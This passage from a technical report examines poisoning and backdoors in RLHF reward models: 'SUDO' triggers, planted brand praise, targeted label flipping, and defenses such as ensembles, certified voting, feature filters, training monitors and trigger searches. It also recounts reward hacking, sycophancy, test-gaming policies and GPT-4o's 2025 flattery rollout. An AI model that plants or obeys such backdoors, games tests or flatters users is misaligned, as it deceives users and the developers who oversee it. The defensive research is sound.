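which pushes the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. This makes the scores comparable, but the minimum remains easy to abuse. Take a harmful request that ends in "SUDO". Four clean members give the harmless answer 1 and the harmful one −1. One corrupted member gives them −2.5 and 2.5. The lowest score for the harmless answer is −2.5 and the lowest for the harmful answer is −1, so the harmful answer wins by 1.5 points, even though four of the five members rank it second.

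With scores centered like this, the minimum favors the answer that the corrupted member scores higher whenever that member's scores for the two answers are further apart than the clean members' scores. This may well happen with a backdoored member, since no honest comparison containing the trigger limits its scores. The other rules work better in this example, where the harmless answer wins by 2 points under the median and by 0.6 under the mean. Subtracting s doesn't change that margin, because the members disagree equally about both answers.

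### Why ordinary ensembles share the poison

The last column of the first table shows the usual case, in which all five members train on the same dataset. The brand has 2,100 wins and 100 losses in that dataset, so each member gives it a weight of about 3.0. Every rule then returns about 3.0, and the members' disagreement is close to zero. Different random seeds won't change this much, because the preference is a regular pattern in the labels that every run can learn.

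Dividing the comparisons at random into five parts doesn't help either. Each part gets about 420 wins and 20 losses, and log(420/20) is again 3.0. The five weights will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. For an unpoisoned brand with 100 wins and 100 losses, the same split would produce a standard deviation of about 0.28. A developer who looked for disagreement would therefore find slightly less of it on the poisoned brand than on the unpoisoned one.

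Splitting the data randomly could help a little more against a trigger, since a network needs a certain number of examples to learn one. In the one-feature model with a penalty on large weights, 212 poisoned comparisons give the trigger combination a weight of 4.0. Dividing them among five ensemble members leaves about 42 each, which still gives a weight of 2.7. Each part has the same poison rate as the full dataset, and all the members are wrong in the same direction.

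### Splitting by source or annotator

Splitting the data is more useful if all the poisoned comparisons go to one member. Suppose all 2,000 came from one website, which also supplied a fifth of the honest comparisons. The member trained on that website's data has 2,020 wins and 20 losses for the brand in its training set, and learns a weight of 4.6 for the brand. The other four learn weights near 0. Taking the median of the five removes the bonus, and their standard deviation of 1.8 is several times what chance would produce.

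The developer can learn from that disagreement where to look, but not which member is wrong. Clean sources can also differ a lot. In the experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues, clean reward models preferred planted praise about twice as often on Stanford Human Preferences as on HH-RLHF. Each model judged answers from its own dataset, so part of this gap may come from the answers. Someone would still have to read the suspicious source's comparisons. If that source is the only one with medical questions, its member may disagree with the others because it judges medical answers more accurately.

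A developer could also divide the data by annotator. Suppose four of the 70 annotators in Wu and colleagues' example of 330,000 safety items are dishonest. If the developer randomly divides the 70 into five groups of 14 and trains one member on each group's data, there is a 79 percent chance that the dishonest annotators land in at least three groups and taint most of the members. With nine groups, at least five members are always clean. Each member would train on about 37,000 items if the work was spread evenly, not far below the 42,500 comparisons in the "SUDO" experiments, so the members could still be useful.

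Five clean members out of nine win a vote only when all five agree. A developer could allow for honest disagreement by using 35 groups of two annotators, with about 9,400 items per group. The four attackers could then corrupt at most four votes and change the lead by at most eight, so a lead of nine, such as 22 to 13, would be safe. This only works if the dataset records who labeled each comparison and nobody can work under several names. An attacker with 20 accounts could defeat either arrangement, and neither protects against poison that enters a public dataset from unknown contributors.

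A developer might instead try to identify bad annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers the likely true labels and prioritizes comparisons with strong consensus. The method addresses honest inconsistency. An attacker who labels carefully except when the prompt contains "SUDO" might still earn a good reliability estimate, particularly if nobody else labels those prompts.

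### A vote with a guarantee

A developer who doesn't know where the poison came from can still limit how many members of an ensemble it reaches. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assign each training item to one of k groups using a hash, a fixed calculation on the item's content. They train a separate classifier on each group and let the classifiers vote. Inserting or deleting one item changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so, ties aside, the result can't change unless the number of inserted or deleted items exceeds half the lead.

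The same logic applies to reward models if each one votes for the better of two answers. Suppose an attacker adds 212 poisoned comparisons to a dataset of about 42,500. The attacker could change 212 votes, so the winning answer would need a lead of more than 424. Even a unanimous ensemble would need more than 424 members, each trained on about 100 comparisons. That is probably too few to train a useful reward model, though a pretrained language model would learn more from 100 examples than a network trained from scratch.

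The vote can require twice as many groups if the attacker alters existing comparisons, as Rando and Tramèr did. Levine and Feizi count an altered item as one deletion and one insertion, because the new version may land in a different group. Guaranteeing the vote against 212 alterations would therefore take about 848 groups of 50. A hash that ignored the prompt and the label would avoid the doubling by keeping an altered comparison in its original group. Levine and Feizi use a similar method against label flips.

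Real reward models also disagree. If 72 percent of the members voted for one answer and 28 percent for the other, the lead would be 44 percent of k, and withstanding 212 insertions would take about 964 members with 44 comparisons each. Members trained on so little data would make more mistakes, which would shrink the lead further.

On images, the strength of the guarantee depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half the test images against more than 500 insertions. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of objects, they could guarantee it against only nine. A version for label flips, in which every classifier also learns from all the training images without their labels, tolerated more than 600 flips on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10. This version assumes that the attacker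 can change only labels, so its guarantee wouldn't cover someone who adds "SUDO" to prompts.

Later research has improved the method without removing the basic trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each item in several groups. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both versions, used with the most data-efficient learner, come within a constant factor of the best protection any defense could give. If this conjecture holds, developers can't expect a new voting scheme to solve the problem.

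*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that Levine and Feizi's guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison. But the guarantee covers one ranking at a time, and it doesn't extend to a policy trained on the reward models' votes. During optimization, the policy tries huge numbers of answers and can settle on those for which the vote is close.

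### Ensembles against natural errors

Most experiments with reward-model ensembles are about reward hacking. A non-exhaustive literature search found no test of an ensemble against deliberately poisoned comparisons. The closest lead was COBRA, which *SAFER* (2025) lists among filters that use heuristics or ensembles to improve preference data.

Coste and colleagues used the "gold" reward model design from Gao and colleagues, in which a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled answers to about 46,000 prompts. They trained five small reward models on all of the resulting comparisons, changing only the random seed, which affected the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer. In half of the experiments, they mislabeled 25 percent of the comparisons to imitate annotator disagreement. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

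With best-of-N, for N up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30 percent when the labels were clean and up to about 75 percent when a quarter of them were wrong. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case. The mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy, as one would expect, because one model's high score can raise the average.

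PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it with almost no loss of quality. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to stop it, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores rose about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean but only about 20 percent when the reward penalized variance, as the theory would suggest.

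This is weaker evidence for ensembles as a defense than it may seem, even though a mislabeling rate of 25 percent is five times the poison rate at which the "SUDO" backdoor reached the policy. The wrong labels did not promote any particular content, so each member generalized from them somewhat differently, and the ensemble could exploit those differences. If 5 percent of the labels had consistently favored one brand, the members would have disagreed much less.

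Eisenstein and colleagues did more to make the ensemble members differ. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on every task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, for example, accuracy on a summarization dataset averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

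Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-N summarization, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the SFT model's 85.3 percent of the time on average, as scored by a larger reward model. The rate rose to 87.3 percent with five reward models from the same pretraining run and to 90 percent with five from different runs. Combining models from different runs might also cancel some of the leanings that reward models pick up from a shared base model.

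The ensemble still failed when all its members made the same mistake. In one experiment, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data were lists, so the comparisons showed no preference for lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists, with three of the individual members and with the full ensemble. On another task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy learned to leave out numbers, and every member gave these answers high scores.

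Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the policy toward outputs unlike those the reward models were trained on, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If five separately pretrained models can agree on a preference their data didn't contain, an ensemble will very likely accept a preference that an attacker put in the data rather than reject it.

Reward models from different developers might be more independent, since their training data differ too, but *HARVE* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this is always enough. It reports tests of eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one manipulated. On average, the models chose the good answer between 67.5 and 84.1 percent of the time, but every model had at least one weak category. On a manipulation called "hedge stripping", which presumably removes expressions of uncertainty, one model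 was right 21 percent of the time and another, from a different developer, 40 percent. Neither model is known to have been poisoned, yet the two would reinforce each other's error in an ensemble.

### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much memory and computing power to run as a single one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training several reward models from the same pretrained language model and averaging their weights into one model. Each reward model trains on the comparisons in a different order, with slightly different settings, and can start from a different point in the same SFT run. On summarization tasks, a policy trained against the averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4 percent of the time, according to a separate preference model.

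Ramé and colleagues also claim that averaging the models' weights works better than averaging their scores when labels are wrong. They argue that each run memorizes wrong labels differently, so averaging the weights weakens the memorized errors and keeps what the runs have in common, whereas averaging the scores leaves those errors in place.

This is plausible for isolated mistakes but less so for a planted preference, because the poisoned comparisons share a feature, such as a brand or a trigger. Each run can learn the preference as a general rule, which averaging would preserve. The method also needs a shared pretrained model, since averaging the weights of separately pretrained networks doesn't usually produce a working model. That rules out the kind of diversity that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

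Dutta and colleagues weakened a backdoor they had planted in a policy by merging its weights with those of other models. A defender would be in a worse position if all the merged models contained the same poison.

Another way to save computing power is to share most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three full reward models with one model that has three output layers. With PPO, the two reached similar gold scores, and both avoided the decline seen with a single reward model. But if the shared part trains on all the data, poison from one source can affect every output layer, even when each layer trains on a different source. This test couldn't reveal that drawback. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which giving each member its own small set of added weights worked better against reward hacking than giving it only its own output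 layer. Those weights might also keep the sources more separate if the rest of the network stayed fixed.

### Searching for answers that divide the models

So far the ensemble has only reacted to whatever the policy happened to write. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement to look for faults in advance. They train a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If r₁ is the target's score and r₂ the second model's, an answer earns

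r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y)

as long as r₁ is above the average score that the target gives the SFT model's answers to that prompt. Any answer below that average earns less. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the search puts most of its effort into finding answers that the second model dislikes.

They attacked three leading open reward models. An attack counted as successful if the target scored the new answer above an ordinary one while a judge considered it worse. With human judges, the attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time against a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83 percent against an Nvidia model with 70 billion, and 79 percent against an Nvidia model with 340 billion. However, the annotators read only 50 examples for each method, and one AI judge put the rate for the 70-billion-parameter model at 24 percent. The faults were simple. The Skywork model gave high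 scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, one Nvidia model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the other to answers without punctuation.

Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. Some transferred weakly when the Skywork model was involved, but none transferred between the two Nvidia models. The models' faults therefore overlapped less than the hedge-stripping result suggests, and an ensemble should catch many errors that any one model would miss.

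Disagreement was informative only when it was large. In a test with a gold reward model, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and an answer's quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers the search had found. Penalizing every small disagreement, as the mean − s rule does, may therefore mostly add noise to training. Bukharin and colleagues flag only answers whose disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above normal.

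They then repair the target by adding about 1,000 comparisons in which an ordinary answer beats one of the flagged answers, and retraining it from scratch. After two rounds of this, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before declining. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 comparisons made the policy worse, perhaps because the flagged answers were too similar.

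None of the targets contained known poison, but the search could be adapted to look for it. The second reward model would have to be trained on different data, because the search misses anything that both models score highly, a limit Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The prompts would have to include the trigger, if there is one. To find planted praise, λ would also need to be lower. Suppose a good answer that names the earplug brand gets 3 from the poisoned model and 0 from the clean one, while gibberish gets 0.1 and −2. With λ = 10, the answer naming the brand scores 3 and the gibberish 20.1, so the search would favor the gibberish. With λ = 1, the gibberish scores only 2.1, so the search would favor the answer naming the brand.

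If the search did find the brand, the repair could undo much of the attack. Adding 1,000 comparisons in which the brand loses would bring its record to 2,100 wins and 1,100 losses, and its weight would fall from 3.0 to 0.65.

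## What signs of corruption appear in the reward model and during training?

Comparing reward models helps only if the developer has a second one with different faults. But even a single training run produces useful evidence, including the losses on individual comparisons and how the finished policy responds to an unusual word. Developers already monitor much of this evidence for signs of reward hacking, and it could also reveal an attack.

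### Losses on individual comparisons

The loss filters that failed against RankPoison and in the tests by Wu and colleagues used losses measured after the reward model had trained on the poison. Measuring losses earlier would help against some attacks. Suppose a reward model already scores harmless answers 2 points above harmful ones when it is first trained on a swapped comparison with "SUDO". The loss on that comparison is 2.13, and it falls to 0.13 once the trigger makes the model score the harmful answer 2 points higher. A developer who recorded losses from the start might notice a group of comparisons whose losses began high and dropped together.

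A planted brand, by contrast, never produces an unusually high loss. If the brand doesn't yet affect the reward model's scores, the model gives each response in the first poisoned comparison a 50% chance of being preferred, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Training then lowers the loss to about 0.05.

Accidental labeling errors, near-ties and unusual prompts also produce high losses. *SAFER* includes a baseline that ranks comparisons by the difference between the two responses' scores, which gives the same order as ranking them by loss. On ordinary safety data, deleting 4 percent of the comparisons by this ranking helped the reward model no more than deleting 4 percent at random.

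### Features inside the reward model

The main method in *SAFER* is to analyze the reward model's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Here the list has 16,384 features, of which 64 can be active at once. Some have a recognizable meaning, such as insulting language or a refusal to give illegal guidance.

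The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.2-1B and 3B on about 102,000 safety comparisons. For each feature, they added up its activation over all the chosen answers (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), then calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest |s| for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32. They then measured how strongly each answer activates the safe features relative to the unsafe ones, and scored each comparison by how much higher the chosen answer is on this measure than the rejected one.

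An attacker can flip the highest-scoring comparisons, which teach safety most strongly, and a defender can delete the lowest-scoring ones, which seem to reward the less safe answer. The table shows the results for the smaller reward model on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

| Change to the data | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Flip 0.5%, chosen by features | 83.1 | 89.1 |
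| Flip 5%, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Flip 5%, chosen by score difference | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Flip 5%, chosen by features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| Delete 4%, at random | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| Delete 4%, chosen by score difference | 92.8 | 88.8 |
| Delete 4%, chosen by features | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The method is worrying as an attack because about 500 flips lowered the reward model's safety score by 9 points, while even 5,000 didn't lower its chat score. Used as a defense, it raised the safety score by 1.9 points, and by 1.6 with the larger reward model. Both gains are larger than the change from random deletions, which was about one point, but they depend on the setup. When the researchers skipped the autoencoder's extra training on safety data, deleting 4 percent lowered the safety score to 90.3.

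The cleaning experiments used ordinary data rather than poisoned data, but the formula suggests which attacks the filter would catch. Flipping a label swaps the chosen and rejected answers, which reverses the sign of the comparison's score. The attack in the table therefore turns the highest scores into the lowest, and a defender with trustworthy features could delete nearly all of the flipped comparisons. RankPoison mostly flips comparisons between two answers of similar safety, so their scores would stay near zero and the filter would keep them.

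A planted brand is unrelated to safety, but an auditor could search all 16,384 features for it. If the feature for the brand with 2,100 wins and 100 losses is equally active each time, and C is 2,200, then s is 2,000/4,400, or 0.45, compared with 0 before poisoning. The top feature in the safety data had an |s| of 0.59, so the brand would rank high if the autoencoder had learned a feature for it. The auditor would still have to separate it from features that people actually prefer.

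The safety features affect the reward. Multiplying one feature's activation by 5 raised the scores of chosen answers by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 points in 20 chat comparisons. But even good features cause false alarms. In one comparison, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story", and the annotator sensibly prefers writing advice to a refusal. The comparison still gets a score of −1.39, as if the annotator had preferred something unsafe.

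### What an average reward can hide

During policy training, most developers track the average reward. Suppose 5 percent of the prompts contain a trigger, and the policy learns to earn 3 extra points on them. The average rises by only 0.15, which would not look suspicious because reward is expected to rise during training.

A plot of the gain on each prompt is more useful. The gain is the score of the current policy's answer minus the score of the reference policy's answer, so any difference in zero point between prompts cancels out. If gains on the other prompts average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the plot shows two separate groups, a large one around 0 and a small one around 3. If the standard deviation is 1, the groups overlap and the small one is only a bulge on the side of the large one.

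The developer can still find the trigger. Out of 1,000 prompts, about 22 ordinary ones and 42 with the trigger would gain more than 2 points. The trigger would appear in two-thirds of these high-gain prompts but only 5 percent of all prompts, so a simple comparison of word counts would rank it near the top.

The plot can also split without any corruption. A policy that learns to refuse dangerous requests may gain several points on those requests and almost nothing on recipes. An attack without a trigger, such as a planted brand, may raise the reward on all prompts together and produce no split. The plot also can't reveal a trigger that never occurs in the training prompts.

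### When an independent judge disagrees

A second way to interpret the reward curve is to score the same answers with a judge that played no part in training. If the training reward keeps rising while the judge's rating falls, the policy is exploiting an error in the reward model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained policies from four language models with PPO and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of the SFT models. With an ordinary reward model, the policies' win rates dropped markedly late in training.

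No one had planted anything in those reward models, so a gap alone is poor evidence of an attack. It is still a reason for the developer to stop and read the answers. The closest test involving poisoning is a simulation by Baumgärtner and colleagues, in which a clean reward model rarely picked the planted brands until they dominated the candidates.

The judge must also score answers to the right prompts. In Rando and colleagues' trigger-finding contest, a clean reward model gave one policy's answers an average of 2.78 without the trigger and −12.09 with it. If 5 percent of a developer's monitoring prompts had contained the trigger, the overall average would still have been 2.04. A per-prompt plot of the clean scores would show the triggered answers far below the rest.

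This check fails if the judge learned from the same poisoned comparisons. It also fails when the planted answers really are better, as in the experiments by Hahm and colleagues.

### Sudden growth in a word or in length

Planted content can spread quickly, as praise for Coca-Cola did in the brand attacks. A developer who doesn't know the brand can still look for this by regularly sampling answers and counting every word in them. Suppose a word appears in 10 of 1,000 answers in one sample and 45 of 1,000 in a later one. If the word's true frequency hadn't changed, an increase that large would occur in about one in a million such comparisons, so it should stand out even in a count of the whole vocabulary.

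Word counts are less suited to detecting opinions, because a policy can express an opinion in many ways. They also work poorly for length, because ordinary training can lengthen answers far more than an attacker does. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO against an unpoisoned reward model, and its answers grew from 142 to 341 tokens, an increase of 140 percent. RankPoison lengthened answers by only 36 percent. An alarm set high enough to ignore the growth in the unpoisoned run would therefore miss RankPoison.

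### Movement away from the starting policy

A jump in the KL divergence from the reference policy is not a reliable sign of corruption, because the divergence measures change of any kind. A corrupted reward model can train a policy to mention a brand without making the divergence unusually large. If the brand's share of answers rises from 1 to 60 percent and nothing else changes, the divergence is about 2.1. Choosing the best of 32 answers with an uncorrupted reward model gives a divergence of about 2.5.

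A backdoor is even harder to see in the average divergence. Raising the rate of harmful answers on triggered prompts from 0.1 to 90 percent requires a divergence of 5.9 on those prompts. If they make up 5 percent of all prompts, the average rises by 0.3. As with reward, plotting the divergence for each prompt would reveal more.

A large KL divergence doesn't show whether the policy has learned something good or bad, since a useful change of format also increases it. Miao and colleagues used KL as a penalty rather than as a warning sign. The penalty kept their policies stable but limited how much they improved.

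### Outliers in a compressed representation

Miao and colleagues propose measuring movement inside the reward model instead. Their reward model, InfoRM, squeezes each answer through an "information bottleneck", a short list of numbers that should keep whatever predicts human preference and discard the rest. Training maximizes

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the input, S the compressed representation and Y the recorded preference. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. (This β sets the strength of the compression and has nothing to do with the KL penalty on the policy.)

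The developer then runs the SFT model's answers through InfoRM and calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ. The distance of a new answer s from this group is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the group normally varies in each direction. If a representation has only two numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, an answer 10 units from the mean is ordinary in the first direction (D = 1) but extreme in the second (D = 10).

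If the SFT answers follow a normal distribution, the chi-squared distribution gives the probability that an answer lies beyond a given Mahalanobis distance from their mean. When two numbers represent each answer, only 1 percent of SFT answers would be farther away than 3.03. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers beyond the 1 percent cutoff, so it should be near 1 percent for a healthy policy.

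Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers in InfoRM's representation. GPT-4 looked for excessive caution, irrelevant replies, and wordy or repetitive text. When a policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Because MOP works on policies trained against other reward models, a developer could use InfoRM just to monitor training while another model supplies the reward. The measure still depends on InfoRM's bottleneck, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking.

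Those results come from natural reward hacking, and the method could be weaker against poisoning. Planted labels make the brand or trigger predict the recorded preference, so the bottleneck is likely to keep it. That could help detection, because a newly common brand would appear as an outlier. But if the attacker also poisoned the SFT data, as in the brand attacks, planted answers are already part of the group that defines what is normal.

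A new but legitimate kind of answer could cause a false alarm, because MOP measures difference from the SFT model and RLHF is meant to produce answers that the SFT model would not have given.

### Training an auditor against a hacker

Beigi and colleagues' method searches for exploits before the real training run. It keeps the reward model fixed and trains two other models against each other. The "Hacker" is a policy that earns reward for high scores and for escaping detection. The "Auditor" is a small classifier that reads the reward model's last internal layer and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good.

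The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. For good ones, the researchers used chosen answers from the comparisons, after checking them against a separate measure of quality. For exploits, they selected the Hacker's answers by

S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the chosen one, divided by the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. If the rejected answer scores 0, the chosen one 2 and the Hacker's 6, G is 2. C is the cosine of the angle between two directions in the internal layer, one from the rejected answer to the chosen answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. With G at 2, if the two directions match, C is 1 and S is 0. If C is 0.2, S is 1.6, and the Hacker's answer probably got its score in a different way from the chosen one.

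During the real run, the method multiplies the reward by the Auditor's probability raised to a power. The table compares this method with ordinary PPO, an average of several reward models, and InfoRM on Llama-3.1-8B.

| | SFT | PPO | Averaged reward models | InfoRM | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 43.7% | 36.4% |
| Mean length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 | 206 | 157 |
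| Coding answers that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% | 18.4% |

The Auditor kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness while removing most of the sycophancy, which here means abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. These results measure how well it restrained a policy, so they don't give its rate of false alarms. Multiplying the reward by a probability also causes trouble when scores are negative. If an answer scores −4 and looks like an exploit, multiplying by a probability of 0.1 raises its reward to −0.4. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so a developer would have to shift the scores before multiplying.

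All three exploits in the table arise without an attacker. The formula for S looks promising against a planted brand, because most prompts have honest comparisons and an answer that gets its high score from the brand would move in an unusual direction. With a backdoor, however, the harmful answer is labeled as preferred in every comparison that contains the trigger. The Hacker's harmful answer then moves in the same direction as the chosen one, so C is close to 1 and the Auditor never receives the harmful answer as an example of an exploit. Checking the chosen answers independently wouldn't fix this, because S still relies on the recorded label.

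The researchers also found that exploits spread between subjects. A Hacker trained only on gaming code tests became 22.5 percent more sycophantic, though it was never rewarded for sycophancy. A sudden change in one behavior may therefore come from an unrelated part of the reward.

### Searching the finished policy for a trigger

If nothing looked wrong during training, a developer can still test the finished policy by trying to find the trigger. The 2024 contest run by Rando and colleagues showed this was possible under favorable conditions. Contestants had the five heavily poisoned policies and the clean reward model, and searched for strings of 5 to 15 tokens that made the policies' answers as harmful as possible.

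The organizers added up each team's average scores on the five policies, and a lower total meant a better attack. The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best three of the 12 valid submissions reached −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4, while five teams ended above zero.

The winners and the second-placed contestant, who recovered "ILoveAppleJuice", compared the policies' internal representations of each token. For four of the policies, this narrowed 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. With 50 candidates, about 300 million five-token strings are possible, compared with more than 10²² for the full vocabulary. The second-placed contestant also found all of another trigger except its exclamation mark, helped by the organizers' hint that some triggers were readable English.

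For one policy, the winners instead found a string that shared no token with the planted trigger but produced even more harmful answers. A defender who found such a string would know that the policy was unsafe, but not that anyone had poisoned it.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the advantages that defenders had in the contest. Its defender has the policy's weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no related policies to compare and can't be sure that there is a backdoor. The benchmark has roughly 800 backdoored models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, some stop refusing harmful requests, some call unsafe messages safe, and some turn negative about everything or about one person.

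The simplest search was the most successful. It tried about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they caused the unwanted behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one, and instead found generic strings that make many models misbehave.

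The 50 percent success rate overstates how well the simple search works, because Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger among the candidates. They tested whether a defender would recognize the trigger after trying it, not whether the defender would think to try it. Even a first-place ranking doesn't always distinguish the trigger from other tokens. On one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. So many tokens broke down another model's refusals that the trigger ranked 345th.

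To separate triggers from these false alarms, the researchers measured how strongly the model's refusal signal depends on its input and weights together. Planted triggers sharply reduced this dependence, but most other successful tokens did not. Filtering tokens by this measure removed most of the false alarms and kept nearly all the triggers.

A trigger based on meaning can be easier to set off than a secret word. A backdoor planted with phrases for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97 percent. But when the trigger is a conversation about a certain person, the defender has no special token to find and has to suspect that person in advance.

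Another possible sign was an unexplained change in scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Compared with a clean model with otherwise identical training, scores fell after attacks on refusals and rose after attacks on sentiment, by up to 10 percent. Few defenders would have such a clean model for comparison.

*ToxScreen* planted its backdoors by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The same kind of search should also find a strong backdoor that came from a corrupted reward model, since the contest's backdoors came from RLHF and contestants found some of them, but it might miss a weak one. At a poison rate of 4 percent, Rando and Tramèr's reward model was badly corrupted while the policy stayed safe. Searching that policy would find nothing, and the developer might then use the same reward model to train the next policy.

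### A corrupted reward with no attacker

In April 2025, an OpenAI update accidentally caused GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts, and encourage anger and impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

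Offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. That comparison was a weak independent check because it measured user approval, as the new reward did. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results and user data instead, which it later called the wrong decision.

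OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday, early use had made it clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the measurements look good.

Two days of public use were enough to reveal the flattery because it appeared in ordinary conversations. A policy that misbehaves only after a secret word could be in public use for just as long without drawing any complaints.
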